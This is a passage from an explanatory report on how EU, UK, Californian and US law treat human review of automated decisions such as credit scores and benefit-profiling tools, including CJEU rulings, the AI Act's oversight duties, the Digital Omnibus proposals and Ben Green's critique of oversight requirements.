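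The SCHUFA ruling concerned a score that one company produced and another used. When a single organisation does both, as a job centre might, the question is usually whether its employee's part in the decision was more than a formality. Poland's very low override rate would suggest that its counsellors' part was only a formality. They could reply that they often chose the answers that produced the profile, but that would be an awkward defence.

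### Explanations after Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on how much an organisation has to explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result.

The CJEU held that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The firm might instead explain how far different data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell a customer that she would have passed if she had paid one overdue bill, or if the firm had recorded her address correctly.

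The firm cannot refuse outright by claiming that the information is a trade secret. It must show the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's.

An explanation of this kind also makes an override easier to justify. A customer who learns that an unpaid bill lowered her score can show that the bill belonged to someone else. A bank employee who sees only the score would have trouble finding that mistake, however much authority she has to override it.

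Under a new EU directive on consumer credit, which national laws had to apply from 20 November 2026, consumers can ask the lender for an explanation and a human review whenever its credit assessment involves automated processing. They don't have to prove that the computer decided alone, which was part of the dispute in the SCHUFA case.

### How other rules define human involvement

Article 22 does not specify how much a person must do for a decision to stop being "solely" automated. The EU's data protection authorities have tried to fill this gap with guidance, quoted in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

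The EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that build "high-risk" systems and the organisations that use them. The high-risk list includes systems for credit scoring, hiring, public benefits and police assessments of who may become a victim of crime. Spain's VioGén would be covered only if its fairly simple formula counts as AI. Under Article 14, a high-risk system must allow the people who oversee it to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The Act also requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

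These duties were due to start in August 2026 but do not apply yet. Legislators agreed a new timetable in May 2026, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the delay has been in force since July. Article 14 will apply to systems on the high-risk list from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

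Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count. The Act also lets organisations make many more solely automated decisions, provided that they inform the people affected and give them a way to object and reach a human. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

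California's definition is the most concrete. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the system's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The definition is part of the rules on automated decision technology that the state's privacy regulator finished in 2025. The rules apply when a company uses a system's output to make decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or health care without human involvement. Companies already using the technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

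An earlier draft of California's rules also covered systems whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, which was close to the CJEU's idea of drawing strongly on a score. The regulator dropped that provision, so a Californian company whose staff meet the three conditions can fall outside the rules even if those staff refuse nearly everyone with a low score.

| Rule | Authority to change the result | Understanding of the score | Enough time | Evidence of actual overrides |
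|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Required by regulators' guidance, not the text | Guidance requires competence | Not mentioned | Not required, but practice can prove reliance |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Required | Required | Not mentioned, though staff must have "support" | Not required |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not spelled out | Not spelled out | Not mentioned | Not required |
| California's rules | Required | Required | Not mentioned, but staff must analyse the output | Not required |

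The time a reviewer has may matter as much as the authority to change the result. A Polish counsellor with four minutes for an interview could change a profile, but she could hardly have analysed it. A review too short for anyone to read the file should fail California's test, although the rules set no minimum time.

None of these definitions directly addresses how an override can affect the person who makes it. A naviHealth case manager who had full authority and understood the prediction well would still have had a target to meet. A regulator could argue that authority isn't real if using it puts someone's job at risk, but under these rules would have to make that argument case by case.

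Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be a poor remedy because staff could meet the quota by overriding cases at random, which makes decisions worse if the model is usually right. It would be better to ask for evidence that staff change the result when they have good reason to. To gather that evidence, an organisation could insert some wrong scores into past cases and measure how many its reviewers catch, or check how people fared after each kind of override, as the Swedish study did.

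### Plans to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The article would list the conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, criticised this as a move away from the general ban.

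The Commission also proposed widening the exception for contracts. At present, a customer can argue that an automated decision wasn't "necessary" for her loan because a loan officer could have assessed her application. Under the proposal, a bank could rely on the exception even if a human could have made the decision.

The EU's member states, which negotiate through the Council, pushed back against part of this. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because it appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, again gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its explanatory notes keep the Commission's point that, for contracts, an organisation isn't barred from using a computer just because a human could make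 the decision. If several automated methods would work equally well, the organisation should use the least intrusive.

The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and the two sides must then negotiate. The current Article 22 applies until they finish.

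Both the Commission's proposal and the May draft change when an organisation may let a computer decide, but they keep the phrase "based solely on automated processing", which determines what counts as a computer's decision. The reasoning in the SCHUFA case would therefore still apply. A wider contract exception might even reduce the number of token reviewers, because a bank that can openly decide by score alone has less reason to pay someone to click "confirm". Its customers would also have a clear right to ask for a human, though that right helps only those who know about it and use it.

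### Binding practical effect in American law

Before a US federal agency adopts a rule that binds people, it must usually publish a draft, invite public comments and respond to the important ones. It can skip these steps for internal procedures and for policy statements that leave its staff free to decide each case, which gives agencies a reason to describe a policy as guidance. Courts look at how staff actually use the policy. If staff treat it as settling cases, a court may find that it is binding in practice and needed public notice and comment.

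A federal appeals court applied the doctrine to a computer model in *McLouth Steel v. Thomas* (1988). The Environmental Protection Agency used the model to predict how far pollutants from a company's waste would spread in groundwater, and so to decide whether the waste could be exempt from strict disposal rules. The agency said it remained free to depart from the model's results. The court found that the agency in fact treated the model as binding, and that McLouth had not had a proper chance to comment on it.

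Arkansas has a similar requirement for state agencies. The state used to let nurses judge how many hours of home care a disabled person needed, then replaced their judgement with an algorithm. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new system because the agency had probably failed to give the public adequate notice of the change.

Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that software can have the same effect even if it never recommends an outcome. The main example is eCAT, the program that the Social Security Administration requires its disability examiners to use when they first assess a claim. eCAT uses screens and required fields to lead examiners through the five steps in the regulations. It then produces a standard explanation of the decision, which judges read if the claimant appeals.

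Talbert worries that the software may leave out a line of reasoning that the regulations allow. An examiner who can't enter an argument can't include it in the explanation. A judge reading the file then can't tell whether the examiner rejected the argument or the software had no place for it. The claimant can't challenge the omission either, because the file contains no sign of it.

In one documented example, version 9.0 of the agency's eCAT software blocked examiners from "inadvertently" using Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to decide a claim. This rule concerns people who can still do heavy work. The agency thereby changed how examiners applied the regulation without amending it.

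The example is weaker than it first appears. If examiners had been using Rule 204.00 in cases where it did not apply, the block only made them follow the law, and it may have saved some claimants from a wrong refusal. Talbert offers no figures on how eCAT has changed decisions. eCAT also isn't a predictive score, so it has no override rate to measure. To find out whether it constrains examiners, researchers would have to compare the arguments in examiners' files before and after a software change.

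Talbert considers the immigration agency's change to its risk tool, mentioned in the section on bail, a stronger case. Officials could still release people, so the change did not formally bind them, but the tool could no longer recommend release.

Under Talbert's proposed test, a system would need public notice and comment if its use is mandatory in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests, it limits the lines of reasoning the law permits, and its output becomes part of the record that courts review. Small changes to a screen or a cut-off would not need this unless they noticeably affected the results, though even a small change to a cut-off can affect thousands of people.

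Notice and comment would not guarantee anyone a human decision, because an agency that follows the procedure can adopt an openly binding formula. In 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld the use of one such formula, a set of tables that includes Rule 204.00. The tables turn a claimant's age, education, work experience and physical capacity into a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled". The doctrine also applies only to government, so banks and private insurers don't have to ask for public comment on their cut-offs.

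### Green's argument against human oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on bail and loan predictions with Yiling Chen, thinks laws requiring human oversight are based on a mistake. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals on government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

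Laws that restrict solely automated decisions apply to few of the disputed cases, because judges and social workers already make the final decision in most of them. An agency can also avoid such a law by adding a person who approves whatever the computer produces. A right to request human review afterwards helps only people who know they have it, and the harm may already have happened by then.

Green argues that discretion does not solve the problem because people use it badly, following wrong advice and rejecting good advice. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges have tended to override recommendations to release people, and their overrides have more often disadvantaged Black defendants.

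The seven documents that require meaningful oversight come closest to setting a real standard, though none defines "meaningful" precisely. They generally call for a reviewer who can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and considers all the relevant information. Green argues that reviewers in most courts can already disagree with the algorithm, which hasn't improved decisions, and that the other two conditions either don't help or are extremely hard to achieve.

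Green's second objection is that oversight rules make faulty tools look acceptable. Allegheny County defended its hotline score partly by pointing out that supervisors had full discretion. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges could decide how much weight to give them. If judges can't tell a good score from a bad one, their discretion is a poor reason to allow the scores. Relying on discretion also shifts the blame for a bad tool from the people who built or bought it to the employee who followed it.

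Green proposes reviewing the institution's choice of tool before anyone uses it. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that it suits the task and that staff make better decisions with it. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it would also need evidence that the oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. Some tools, such as Poland's profiling system, would probably fail this review no matter how many people supervised them.

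### Whether people can oversee algorithms

People can sometimes do what these laws ask, as Allegheny's staff did when they made up for many of the faulty scores. Green mentions the study that found this but contrasts it with evidence that wrong advice makes experts less accurate. Later field research is also mixed. The child welfare teams in Larimer County did well, but most of the bail judges and Swedish caseworkers did poorly.

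Much of this disagreement is about what the reviewer knows. A reviewer who sees only the score and the facts behind it has little to add. But the hotline screeners could open the original records and had heard the caller. A law could require this kind of access, which is easier to check than whether a reviewer's involvement was "meaningful".

Review before adoption can miss problems that appear only after an agency starts using a tool. An inspection of the model and its test results could have missed Allegheny's database fault, because the model was sound but the live system was feeding it wrong facts. It is also hard to prove that staff will work well with a tool they have never used. A small randomised trial would help, and two Colorado counties managed to run one. An agency would still need to check the scores and overrides for as long as it used the tool.

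A human decision can also be worth having even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Article 22 entitles people to put their case to someone who can respond, which many would want before losing a benefit or a loan. They may also supply a fact that neither the model nor the first reviewer had, which can improve the decision. But Green makes a serious point that few people use such rights. Most denials of nursing-home admission went unchallenged, although nearly all the appeals succeeded.
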